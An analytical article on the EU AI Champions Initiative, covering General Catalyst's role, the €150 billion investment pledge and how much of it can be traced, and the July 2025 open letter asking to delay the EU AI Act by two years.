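# The EU AI Champions Initiative and its 2025 letter asking for a pause in the AI Act

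## The launch in Paris in February 2025: organisers, members and aims

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition of European companies that General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, launched in Paris in February 2025. It became known for pledging €150 billion of investment over five years and for an open letter in July 2025 that asked the European Commission to delay the main duties in the EU's AI Act for two years. Airbus, Siemens, SAP and the French model developer Mistral AI joined at the start. With these members, the organisers could claim to speak for European industry while the EU was still working out how to apply the Act. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of the duties covered by the letter.

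Supporters, investors and signatories have different roles that are easy to confuse. Companies join the initiative as supporters. The pledged money belongs to more than 20 investment firms, including General Catalyst. Individual executives signed the letter, but the heads of some large supporters, such as SAP and Siemens, did not.

### The law at issue

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A company that puts one on the market has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product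 already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. For chatbots, the main duty is to ensure that users can tell they are dealing with a machine. Most other software has hardly any new duties.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because one model can serve thousands of uses, harmless or not. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

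These duties started on different dates. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, about a week before the launch in Paris. The GPAI duties were due in August 2025, those for Annex III systems in August 2026 and those for Annex I products in August 2027. When the companies first called for simpler rules, almost none of the law applied to them yet, so they could complain only about uncertainty over future duties.

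### At the Élysée

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was hosting the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies. The European Commission announced beforehand that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and two of her executive vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, would meet European heads of state and government and chief executives at the Élysée Palace on the Monday, 10 February. The organisers unveiled the initiative there. (One copy of their press release has the 11th, but Fortune (2025) and Eunews (2025) both support the earlier date.)

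The release, preserved in Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*, lists the leaders of 15 countries besides France as participants in the discussion, including Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Greece, but not Italy or Spain. Only "a select group of CEOs" was to join the politicians. Technology executives from the companies were to meet the next day to plan how to speed up the use of AI. General Catalyst and the Commission both wrote before the discussion, so their texts list the guests and the agenda but don't report what was said.

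When the initiative launched, its organisers wrote that they wanted to work with the Commission and national governments on a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework". Their other aims were to attract talent and capital, get established industries to use AI, and make European companies more competitive.

### General Catalyst and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg

General Catalyst is about 25 years old and opened its first European office, in London, in 2021. Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $33 billion in assets; a later speaker biography, Bits & Pretzels' *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, gives $43 billion. General Catalyst expanded in Europe by merging with La Famiglia, a Berlin fund that invested in very young companies and had close ties to German industrial families and firms. The two announced the merger in October 2023, in General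 Catalyst's *Our Growing Family* (2023), and completed it in 2024. Sifted found that nearly all of La Famiglia's original investors had left or were leaving by the spring of 2025. One investor close to General Catalyst told the site that the purpose of the deal was to get La Famiglia's founding partner, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

Zu Fürstenberg leads the initiative. At the launch she was General Catalyst's head of Europe, and she has since become its president. The press release describes her as "entrusted with coordinating the groundwork" but does not identify who entrusted her. She sits on the boards of Mistral and of Helsing, a German defence company. In her profile on General Catalyst's site, *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, she mentions "various lobbying efforts" and her part in the debate on the AI Act. Hemant Taneja, the firm's chief executive, told Sifted, "We stay away from politics;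 we focus on policy."

She thinks Europe has handed too much to others. In General Catalyst's *From La Famiglia to GC Famiglia* (2025), she writes that over five decades Europe outsourced defence and digital technology to the United States, hardware to China and energy security to Russia, and that technology may be the only way to undo this fast enough. She also told Sifted that Europe needs much larger sums of capital to close its productivity gap with the United States, and that she was sad to see start-ups she had backed early "float away" when they outgrew her fund. General Catalyst is itself American, so there is an obvious tension in its offer to remedy Europe's dependence on America. Taneja argues that the AI industry has to be local if Europe is to keep the gains, and he gives this as a main reason for the firm's large investment in Mistral. He does not discuss there who owns the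 local industry.

### What the organisers disclose

The legal status of the EU AI Champions Initiative is unclear. Its home page lists no legal entity or funder, and the only person it names as staff is zu Fürstenberg, who signs the mission statement. The page also mentions an "organizing team" without naming its members, and its copyright line reads "EU AICI". The most likely explanation is that the initiative is a project of General Catalyst with no legal personality of its own, but the organisers do not say so on the page. They also give no number there from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the Commission and the European Parliament declare their interests and spending. It is uncertain whether the initiative has an entry in the register under its own or another name.

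The Bundestag's lobby register, which covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, has an entry for La Famiglia GmbH, a company at General Catalyst's Berlin address (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The company declared lobbying costs of between €170,001 and €180,000 for 2025 and 1.25 full-time equivalent staff. It named five lobbyists, including zu Fürstenberg, and listed EU legislation as one of its fields. The only concrete proposal in the entry is for a European defence technology programme, and the entry does not mention the initiative, so the sum cannot be treated as all or part of the initiative's budget.

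The entry dates from 14 November 2025, nine months after Paris. Four days later, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, attended a meeting between the initiative and investors in Berlin. A photograph in Neuhann's *KI*, an article for the German broadcaster ZDF, shows them there with zu Fürstenberg. The organisers have thus had access to national leaders at least twice. Outsiders still cannot tell who pays for the initiative's work.

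### The supporters

The launch release gives the number of companies as more than 60 but lists 71 names, counting Airbus and its defence division separately. About two thirds are German or French. The most visible members are large industrial groups such as Siemens, Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, Saab, the car-parts maker ZF and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Energy companies include EDF, E.ON and TotalEnergies. Financial members include BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank, the insurer Axa and younger firms such as the payments company Adyen. The list also includes business software companies such as SAP, Dassault Systèmes and Celonis, consumer brands such as L'Oréal and Heineken, publishers, and the holding companies of old industrial families, such as Exor and Wallenberg Investments.

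The members also include start-ups. Mistral builds language models, and Black Forest Labs builds models that generate images. Most of the others apply AI to a particular field, such as protein design (Cradle), medical research (Owkin) or factory supply chains (Pelico). These groups have different interests. Volkswagen mostly buys AI or builds it into its products, so it worries about the rules for high-risk systems, while Mistral is a GPAI provider and faced duties starting in August 2025.

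The EU AI Champions Initiative now has more than 110 supporters, which together have a stock-market value of over $3 trillion and provide over 3.7 million jobs. EU-Startups' *Europe's AI push* (2025) gave the same jobs figure for the launch group alone, so either the later supporters employ few people or nobody has updated the figure.

To join, an organisation fills in a form on the website expressing its support. The organising team reviews the form and contacts the organisations it selects, which "may be featured" on the public list. The page sets out no selection criteria, fee or obligations for supporters. A company's name on the list is therefore evidence of general sympathy with the aims, but does not commit the company to every demand the organisers make.

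### General Catalyst's stakes in the companies it speaks for

General Catalyst has invested in at least eight of the 71 launch supporters. Tech.eu's *General Catalyst* (2026), a database profile with figures up to November 2026, lists funding rounds for six of them among the firm's largest European deals. The totals below are what all investors put into those rounds, so General Catalyst's own share is smaller.

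| Supporter | Business | Rounds General Catalyst joined | Total of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | language models | 3 | €5.3 billion |
| Helsing | defence software and drones | 3 | €2.2 billion |
| Parloa | AI agents for customer service | 2 | €406 million |
| Black Forest Labs | image-generating models | 2 | €286 million |
| Shift Technology | software for insurers | 2 | €206 million |
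| Sword Health | digital physiotherapy | 1 | €145 million |

The other two are Deel and Personio, payroll and personnel software companies that zu Fürstenberg counts among her early investments. Smaller holdings would not show up in such a ranking, so eight is a minimum. General Catalyst led Mistral's €468 million round in June 2024 and Helsing's €450 million round a month later, according to BeBeez (2025). The firm held about 12% of Helsing in early 2025, when Sifted put the company's value at about €5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about €600 million.

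The firm's policy proposals bear directly on these companies. Its report for the launch recommends that regulators ask model providers for documentation and reserve closer oversight for particular applications, which would suit Mistral and Black Forest Labs. It also recommends that governments become early customers of European AI companies in defence, healthcare and energy. Procurement matters far more to Helsing than relief from the AI Act, because Helsing sells to defence ministries and the Act does not cover systems made only for military use. Personnel software can fall under Annex III of the Act when it helps to choose whom to hire.

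None of this makes the proposals wrong. Most of the launch supporters have no known tie to General Catalyst, and companies like ASML and Siemens can form their own views of EU rules without a venture capital firm. La Famiglia GmbH states in the German register that it raises themes relevant to General Catalyst's portfolio companies but does not aim to represent the interests of any one of them. A fund with stakes in model builders, insurance software and defence might also see problems that a single company would miss. But the release gives only zu Fürstenberg's post at General Catalyst and does not mention that she sits on the boards of two supporters. A minister who read it would have correctly seen her as a coordinator of European industry, but might not have known that she was also an investor who stood to gain or lose a good deal from the result.

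### The argument of *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI*

General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025) sets out the organisers' aims most fully. Zu Fürstenberg led the work with four co-authors, two of whom, Linda Jäck and Franziska Hempelmann, are now listed as lobbyists in the German register. They drew on conversations with leaders of more than 60 organisations and on charts from the consultancy McKinsey, and they write that the analysis is theirs alone. The supporters did not adopt the report as a joint programme.

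The launch report starts from Europe's failure in the internet age. American and Chinese companies had huge home markets with one language, grew fast on consumer services, and used the profits to build the cloud computing that European businesses now rent. The report argues that AI can go differently. The price of running a model of a given quality had fallen more than a hundredfold in two years, and developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek had trained good models for a fraction of the earlier cost, so early spending did not seem to guarantee a lasting lead. The report also predicts that AI agents will cope with paper records and old computer systems, which would let companies that are behind on digital technology skip a stage. It therefore recommends that Europe concentrate on applying AI in the industries where it is already strong and holds data that nobody else has.

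The headline figure in the initiative's report is productivity growth of up to 3% a year until 2030, based on a McKinsey chart. In that chart, growth reaches 3.1% if automation is adopted quickly and workers spend all the hours it frees on other work, and 2.5% if they spend only 80% of those hours that way. With late adoption, growth is 0.2 or 0.3%. The 3% figure is therefore a best case, and depends almost entirely on how quickly companies adopt the technology. The report also gives McKinsey's estimate of $575 billion in added value as €575 billion, and that estimate includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

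The paper's recommendations follow from this. It says there are six but lists five. It recommends that companies be able to pool data within their sectors under common rules. For example, firms working with health records now have to move their algorithms from hospital to hospital because they cannot bring the data together. The paper also recommends that governments speed up permits for data centres and grid connections, and that industry agree on common designs for them. It also calls for easier financing for AI companies and a public campaign to build trust and skills.

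In its longest recommendation, General Catalyst asks the EU to harmonise and simplify more than 100 technology laws and to deal with "real harms, rather than hypothetical risks". It complains that small companies cannot tell customers and investors which risk class their product will fall into under the AI Act, and that large ones are unsure when they count as the provider of a system and when only as its user. It also objects that the Act requires good training data while the EU's data protection law limits the reuse of data collected for another purpose, and that each member state chooses its own supervisors and penalties, so a start-up faces "27 different compliance schemes".

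That last complaint is overstated, since the duties in the Act are the same in all 27 countries and only the enforcement differs. The others are more persuasive, but the report doesn't say how many interviewees raised each one, and all the interviewees work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Elsewhere the report counts the trust created by European regulation as a competitive advantage, especially in finance and healthcare, but it doesn't estimate how much of that trust would remain after the simplification.

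The February 2025 recommendations called for guidelines well ahead of the deadlines and consistent enforcement across the member states, but not for a delay. That spring, zu Fürstenberg told Sifted that the problem was less any one law than "the lack of clarity and the lack of guidance". By July, a month before GPAI providers' duties began, the guidance for them was still unpublished, and she had signed the letter asking for a two-year delay.

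## The €150 billion pledge and what can be traced of it

In February 2025 the organisers of the EU AI Champions Initiative asked for simpler rules and announced that more than 20 international investors were ready to spend €150 billion on AI in Europe over five years. Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe* reproduces their launch text in full. They named ten of the investors: Balderton, Blackstone, CVC, DST Global, EQT, General Catalyst, Insight, KKR, Lightspeed and Warburg Pincus. Some, such as Balderton and Lightspeed, are venture capital firms that back start-ups. Blackstone and KKR are large private equity firms that also invest in data centres and power supply. The difference matters because the €150 billion covers energy and data centres as well as AI companies and ordinary businesses that use AI.

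The investors would spend the money only once Europe had a "transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework" and offered them projects worth backing. The organisers did not define such a framework or say who would judge whether Europe had met these conditions. Any fund looks for viable opportunities before it invests, so an investor who spent nothing could still claim to have kept the promise.

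The organisers described the €150 billion as "new capital and previously raised funds", so investors had already raised some of it. Private funds usually collect money from pension funds, insurers and other institutions, then invest it over several years. A firm like Balderton, which specialises in European start-ups, would have invested in Europe anyway. The launch text does not separate old money from new or give an amount for any single investor.

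### From "stand ready" to "committed"

Much of this was left out as the figure was repeated. The organisers themselves called the money "earmarked" in a heading just above the paragraph that stated the condition. HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches EU AI Champions Initiative* (2025) reported that the investors "have committed" it, and Techzine wrote that it "will be made available". Euronews (2025) attributed the plan to 20 "major corporations, firms, and startups", which confuses the investors who made the pledge with the supporters.

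Von der Leyen did much the same in Paris, welcoming a pledge from "providers, investors and industry". *From Frameworks to Factories*, by Warso and Keseru (2026) of the think tank Open Future, quotes the speech. In the launch text, only the investors had offered money, not Airbus, Volkswagen or the other supporters.

Later in 2025, the Commission and the initiative both declined to be interviewed about the money for *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A spokeswoman for the initiative wrote that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion", which is close to the original wording. "Activate" would suit money that the funds already held, but she did not explain the word or give further details.

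### The Commission's €50 billion

On 11 February, the day after the unveiling at the Élysée, von der Leyen announced that the Commission would "top up" the pledge by €50 billion through a programme called InvestAI, with the aim of mobilising €200 billion in total. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the total includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories. These are computing centres large enough to train the most advanced models.

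Little of the public money was new either. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and the Commission cannot add to it alone. It can only move money within existing programmes, as Warso points out in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026). Fortune reported at the time that the first EU funds would come from existing programmes with a digital component. The gigafactory fund is meant to rely mainly on InvestEU, which guarantees loans and investments by the European Investment Bank and other lenders so that they can take more risk. It does not spend money directly. Warso thinks the €50 billion probably includes contributions from member states too, but von der Leyen did not make this clear.

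In June 2026, Warso and Keseru found that the €20 billion fund still had no final legal or financial structure. The Commission and the European Investment Bank Group had signed a memorandum in December 2025 that named them as partners but did not fix what each would pay. A January 2026 regulation lets the EU cover up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost and leaves the rest to member states and private partners. The public programme therefore also relies on private money, and a pledging investor that supplied some of it could presumably count it towards the €150 billion.

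If the €200 billion is spread over five years, it comes to €40 billion a year, twice the EU's 2018 target of €20 billion a year from public and private sources together. Warso and Keseru call it a tenfold increase, but that compares the whole sum with one year's target.

### The claim of €20 billion

By November 2025, the initiative claimed that about €20 billion had been mobilised for European AI companies and projects since its launch, according to *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025), an article in the German business daily Handelsblatt.

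The pledge averages €30 billion a year over five years. About 15% of that period had passed, so an even pace would have produced about €23 billion. The claimed €20 billion, 13% of the total, would put the investors almost on schedule if it is part of the €150 billion. Kerkmann and Bomke list no deals to support the claim, and the word "mobilised" doesn't specify who paid.

In September 2025 ASML reportedly invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. ASML is a supporter of the initiative but not one of the ten named investors. Its investment may well be in the €20 billion, since it went to a European AI company in the right months, but it would not show whether Blackstone or EQT had kept their pledges. Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* reports that Mistral raised another €3 billion a year later in a round led by Samsung,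 which is not one of the ten either. Pledging investors may have joined that round, but the full €3 billion cannot be credited to them.

In July 2026 the EU AI Champions Initiative's website listed neither the €150 billion figure nor a running total, and the latest activity it showed was the open letter of July 2025. Warso and Keseru found that neither the Commission nor the participating companies had published details of how the money would be distributed. They attributed this partly to how new the initiative was.

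### Eighteen partnerships in Berlin

On 18 November 2025, France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) reports that companies unveiled 18 AI partnerships there, worth a combined €1 billion. AFP attributes the figure to an unnamed "EU initiative", but the sum matches the one in Kerkmann and Bomke's account of the EU AI Champions.

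Several of the deals involve start-ups in which General Catalyst has a stake. Black Forest Labs announced that Mercedes-Benz was using its image models for marketing and design. The insurer Allianz plans to have software agents from Parloa handle standard enquiries and claims notifications. Allianz already had 90 AI bots from a competitor, Cognigy, and had reportedly just extended that contract. Helsing and Mistral agreed to develop military models for tasks such as target recognition and sensor data analysis, expanding a partnership begun in February.

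These agreements are between suppliers and customers, or between two developers. They can bring a start-up revenue and a well-known customer, both of which appeal to investors. But buying a product, as Mercedes does, is different from investing in a company, as KKR does, and it is unclear how the initiative arrived at €1 billion. In Handelsblatt's selection of announcements, only Nextcloud, which makes office software, gives an amount, €250 million over five years. It was already spending tens of millions a year on research and development, so part of that sum may continue its existing budget. Its plan may also be unrelated to the initiative, since other companies used the summit for announcements too.

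Chancellor Merz said in Berlin that companies were pledging a much larger sum, €12 billion, for Europe's digital future, but he gave no details. AFP does not connect this sum with the initiative. The €12 billion might include the €1 billion or some of the €20 billion, so adding the figures could count the same deals twice.

### Is €30 billion a year a lot?

Warso reports that venture investors put about $17.5 billion into European AI companies in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion in 2024. She also cites a much broader OECD estimate, which includes what companies and governments spend on adopting AI.

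| Yardstick | Amount a year | The pledge's €30 billion in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funding for European AI, 2024 | just over $10 billion | about three times as much |
| Venture funding for European AI, 2025 | about $17.5 billion | about twice as much |
| EU target of 2018, public and private | €20 billion | one and a half times as much |
| All AI investment in the EU, 2023 (OECD) | about €257 billion | 12% |

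The pledge is very large compared with venture funding, but modest beside the OECD's total. The OECD's total is probably the fairer comparison, because the pledge covers data centres, energy and ordinary businesses that use AI. The November claim also suggests this. The €20 billion claimed is about $23 billion, which is more in nine months than European AI companies raised in venture funding in the whole of 2025. The initiative must have counted a good deal besides venture capital, or used a much wider definition of an AI company.

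Such definitions vary a lot. In May 2026 Warso and Keseru searched two commercial databases for AI companies founded in Europe since 2020 and found 8,036 in Crunchbase and 13,361 in Dealroom. Many venture totals for Europe also include Britain, where AI start-ups in London alone raised $7.1 billion in 2025, according to the technology investor Prosus (2026). Comparing the pledge with any of these totals proves little without a list of the investors and deals that the initiative counts.

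### Was the capital coming anyway?

Warso asks whether the €150 billion is new money or mostly a label for investments that the same firms would have made anyway. She suspects that much of it was already going to Europe, where AI companies were maturing and much of the talent was based, while American AI companies had become expensive relative to their revenue.

The organisers partly concede the point by including "previously raised funds". Private investment in European AI had also grown by about 60% in the year before the pledge, according to Stanford University figures in Communications of the ACM. Venture funding kept rising in 2025 while the AI Act remained unamended, so investors were evidently willing to invest under the existing rules. Some may have invested more because they expected the EU to simplify those rules. A proper test would compare what the 20 or so firms put into European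 AI before and after February 2025, and allow for the growth of AI investment elsewhere. That would require every pledging investor's name and figures. I can only guess at the share, but Warso's suspicion is probably right about a good part of the money.

The pledge would also do little to reduce Europe's reliance on American finance. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), 73% of lead investors in European AI companies at the later growth stage are American. Six of the ten named investors behind the pledge are also American.

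### Who sets the conditions

Investors can gain influence even from money they would have invested anyway, if governments fear losing it. Warso takes this argument from Leevi Saari, who studied 110 European AI start-ups and their 826 funders. When a state finances industry, it can attach conditions, such as where a company builds its factories. Saari argues that the EU has too little public money for its AI ambitions and therefore needs private financiers who share its aims. Those financiers may then attach conditions of their own, such as lighter regulation. He calls this an "inversion of conditionality".

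Saari mapped which of these financiers had invested in the same companies. Only 50 of the 826 had backed three or more of the start-ups. La Famiglia, now part of General Catalyst, was among the best connected. Investors from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association had just over half of the connections in the network.

The map identifies people who are well placed to influence policy, but it doesn't show whether they did. For that, Saari relies on the order of events, in which the pledge and the policy report came first, then the meeting with heads of government, then the letter. His data also count small and large investments equally and leave out data centres, where firms like Blackstone and KKR are prominent. The French state investment bank and several rich European families are also important funders, so governments do have other partners.

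The initiative's own figure weakens the idea that investors held their money back. If pledging investors did supply €20 billion by November 2025, they did so eight months before the EU amended the AI Act. The condition would then have served mainly as an argument for deregulation, which is close to Warso's view.

Warso and Keseru go further and write that the companies tied the €150 billion to the two-year delay in the July letter. This mixes up two documents. The condition on the €150 billion comes from the launch text, which doesn't request a delay. The letter's signatories never mention the money and argue only that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal".

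### The case for rules and customers

The organisers answer that capital follows clear rules and industrial demand. General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) argues that Europe has to simplify its laws and remove barriers to growth, while established companies and AI developers work together. Zu Fürstenberg described this to Sifted as a "functional flywheel". Roughly, a large company buys from a start-up, the revenue attracts investors, and their money pays for a better product that wins more customers. On this view, the condition only describes what makes investment worthwhile.

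The point about customers is persuasive. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the AI research firm Evident, told Communications of the ACM that she saw no evidence that InvestAI was being deployed fast enough. But she also blames Europe's lag on slow adoption and on the distance between ordinary businesses and AI developers, which is the problem the Berlin partnerships address.

These three deals offer less support for the part about rules. Marketing images and routine customer service generally fall outside the high-risk category, and purely military systems are exempt from the AI Act. Mercedes-Benz, Allianz and Helsing could therefore go ahead without the delay that the July letter requested. The rules might well determine whether someone invests in hiring software or medical devices, but none of the deals involves either.

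## The July 2025 letter: what it asked, who signed and how Brussels answered

In an open letter dated 3 July 2025 and headed "Stop the Clock", the leaders of about 50 companies and associations asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Act's deadlines were getting close, and the documents meant to tell companies how to meet them were late.

### Duties without instructions

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as Mistral, had to meet their obligations under the Act from 2 August 2025. Experts were drafting a Code of Practice to show them how, and Mukherjee and Foo, writing for Reuters, gave 2 May as its original publication date. At the start of July, about four weeks before the deadline, there was still no final text.

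For high-risk systems, the missing documents were technical standards. The AI Act requires good data and human oversight, for example, and the standards are meant to spell out what engineers must do to meet these requirements. Companies don't have to use the standards, but a system that follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to finish, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation for national governments. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. By September 2025, the first standards were projected for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

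The idea of a clock-stop came from sustainability policy, where the EU had just used one to postpone some of its rules. Poland, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025, passed on a proposal to do the same for technology laws whose standards were not ready. The Council's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note dated 2 June, attributes the proposal to organisations that Poland had consulted. Those consulted at a round table in April included BusinessEurope, Digital Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

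Ministers discussed a pause on 6 June. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted to postpone every provision that did not yet apply by two years, the same delay the executives later requested. The Spanish minister, Óscar López, replied, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late.

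American business groups also supported a delay. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Helzer and Torres (2025) backed the Polish idea on the day of the meeting. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, asked for a pause. By then Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had become the first head of government to call for one, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called the rules confusing because they were taking effect without common standards.

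Virkkunen said around the end of June that she would decide by late August, as Roccia noted in *A view from Brussels*. The Commission was therefore still undecided when the executives wrote, and several governments already agreed with them.

### What the executives wrote

The signatories addressed the letter to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and Séjourné, who had all been on the guest list for the launch in Paris, and to Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification. They began by praising Europe's balance between regulation and innovation, and counted "regulatory guardrails" among its advantages. They complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were upsetting this balance, harming AI developers and every industry that wanted to use AI on a large scale.

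In the text published on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website, the signatories did not name any article of the AI Act that they found unclear or any law that the Act overlaps with, and they gave no estimate of what compliance would cost.

Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a signatory's company that makes software for online marketplaces, explained its more concrete concerns in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). A company that substantially modifies someone else's AI system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, but Weber said "no one is able to define what a substantial modification means". He also shared the concern in the launch report about 27 national regulators, and feared that American developers might withhold their models from Europe. Yet he said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". His comments are a good argument for guidance on a few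 definitions, but a weaker one for delaying the rest of the Act.

The executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year clock-stop that would move the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to August 2028 and the GPAI duties from August 2025 to August 2027. They put "e.g." before "high-risk AI systems", so they may have had other duties in mind too. They did not mention the separate 2027 date for Annex I products.

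The GPAI half of the request had almost no chance of succeeding in time, because Parliament and the Council would have had to adopt any amendment the Commission proposed within 30 days. The duties were also less pressing than their August 2025 start date suggested, since the Commission would not enforce them against companies such as Mistral for at least a year. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said enforcement would begin only in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

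The signatories wanted the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules". These aims conflict. A company can use a plain clock-stop to prepare, because the duties stay the same, but if lawmakers spend that time rewriting the duties, a sensible company will wait to see the result before spending much on compliance. The signatories clearly hoped for a rewrite. They wanted changes for GPAI models, high-risk systems and "broader digital regulations", and said they had developed detailed proposals, but did not include any in the letter.

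The signatories did not ask the EU to repeal the Act. They described themselves as committed to "trustworthy, human-centric AI" under "simplified and practical regulation". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted them as writing that their request was not "a call for delay for delay's sake". The published letter does not contain that sentence, but start-up founders had used a similar phrase in their own letter three days earlier.

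### The 58 signatories

The initiative's site listed 58 signatories in July 2026, more than early reports gave. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), which drew on the Financial Times, put the number at 44 companies. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) put it at 46 executives, and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* at 49. An early list of employers in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries. The eight signatories missing from it are two trade associations and six technology companies, including the image-editing firm Photoroom. If that list was complete when it appeared, no large industrial group signed after the first few days.

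| Group | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies | 24 | Airbus, ASML, Axa, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, TotalEnergies |
| Start-ups and younger technology companies | 28 | Mistral, Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs, Celonis, Mirakl, Owkin |
| Trade associations | 5 | ASD (aerospace and defence), German AI Association, German Startup Association |
| The initiative itself | 1 | Jeannette zu Fürstenberg |

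The division between the first two rows is rough, because companies like Celonis and the coach operator Flix started with venture capital and are now large. An association's signature doesn't show how many of its members agreed.

Only a few of these companies, including Mistral and probably Black Forest Labs, develop general-purpose models. Most of the others had an indirect interest in the GPAI rules. SiliconANGLE reported that many European business leaders feared that using a large language model would bring them under the same rules as its developer, or make them liable for copyright infringement. For some signatories, such as the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker, the link with the AI Act is hard to see. Either might use AI to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use, but the Act is unlikely to be among their larger worries. Their signatures are better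 evidence of general impatience with EU regulation than of a particular problem with this law.

Zu Fürstenberg signed on behalf of "EU AI Champions" rather than General Catalyst, which has stakes in at least four of the signatory companies (Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Parloa and Personio).

SiliconANGLE reported that the coalition had 110 companies at the time, so about half of the supporters did not sign. Volkswagen, Deutsche Bank, E.ON, L'Oréal and Helsing had joined at the launch but are not on the list. Companies may have stayed off it because they disagreed with the letter, were cautious or had not finished their legal review.

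### Siemens, SAP, Alphabet and Meta

Siemens chief executive Roland Busch told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in July 2025 that he had declined to sign because the request did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he saw no point in a pause unless lawmakers used it to change the rules themselves. His criticism was a little unfair, because the signatories had asked for such changes too. Busch also called the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected products, "toxic" for digital business models.

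SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, made similar criticisms in the same interview. He wanted Europe to reform its data rules before investing heavily in data centres, and said that no customer's AI project at SAP had stalled for lack of computing capacity. The published accounts don't give his reason for not signing. Neither man was defending the AI Act's timetable. In spring 2026 both signed a letter with the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and others that called for radically simpler digital rules, as heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports.

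Kroet listed Siemens among the signatories, but the company on the list is Siemens Energy, a separate business. More misleadingly, Ashcroft's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* included Alphabet and Meta, which are not on the list, among the "more than 45 European companies" behind the letter. Reuters' *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) also described them as signatories.

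The confusion over whether Alphabet and Meta signed the letter probably goes back to CCIA Europe's appeal of 26 June, since both companies are members. Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) then mentioned them in the same sentence as Mistral and ASML, as companies that had recently urged a delay. The sentence was accurate but easy to misread as a list of signatories. Alphabet and Meta did not sign the letter, though they wanted much the same thing as the European companies that month.

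### The founders' letter

On 30 June a separate group of start-up founders and investors had published its own appeal. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, told Sifted that Kristersson's stand had inspired him to write it. He gathered close to 30 supporters within days, and more than 30 according to later reports. They included Anton Osika of the AI coding company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings.

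The founders wanted a pause until there was legal clarity, rather than for two years, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), and pointed to the unfinished Code of Practice. In the passage quoted in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), they used the phrase "a rushed ticking time bomb" to describe a hasty rollout, in contrast to the workable plan they wanted. Several outlets, including Verdict (2025), reported that they had used it to describe the AI Act itself.

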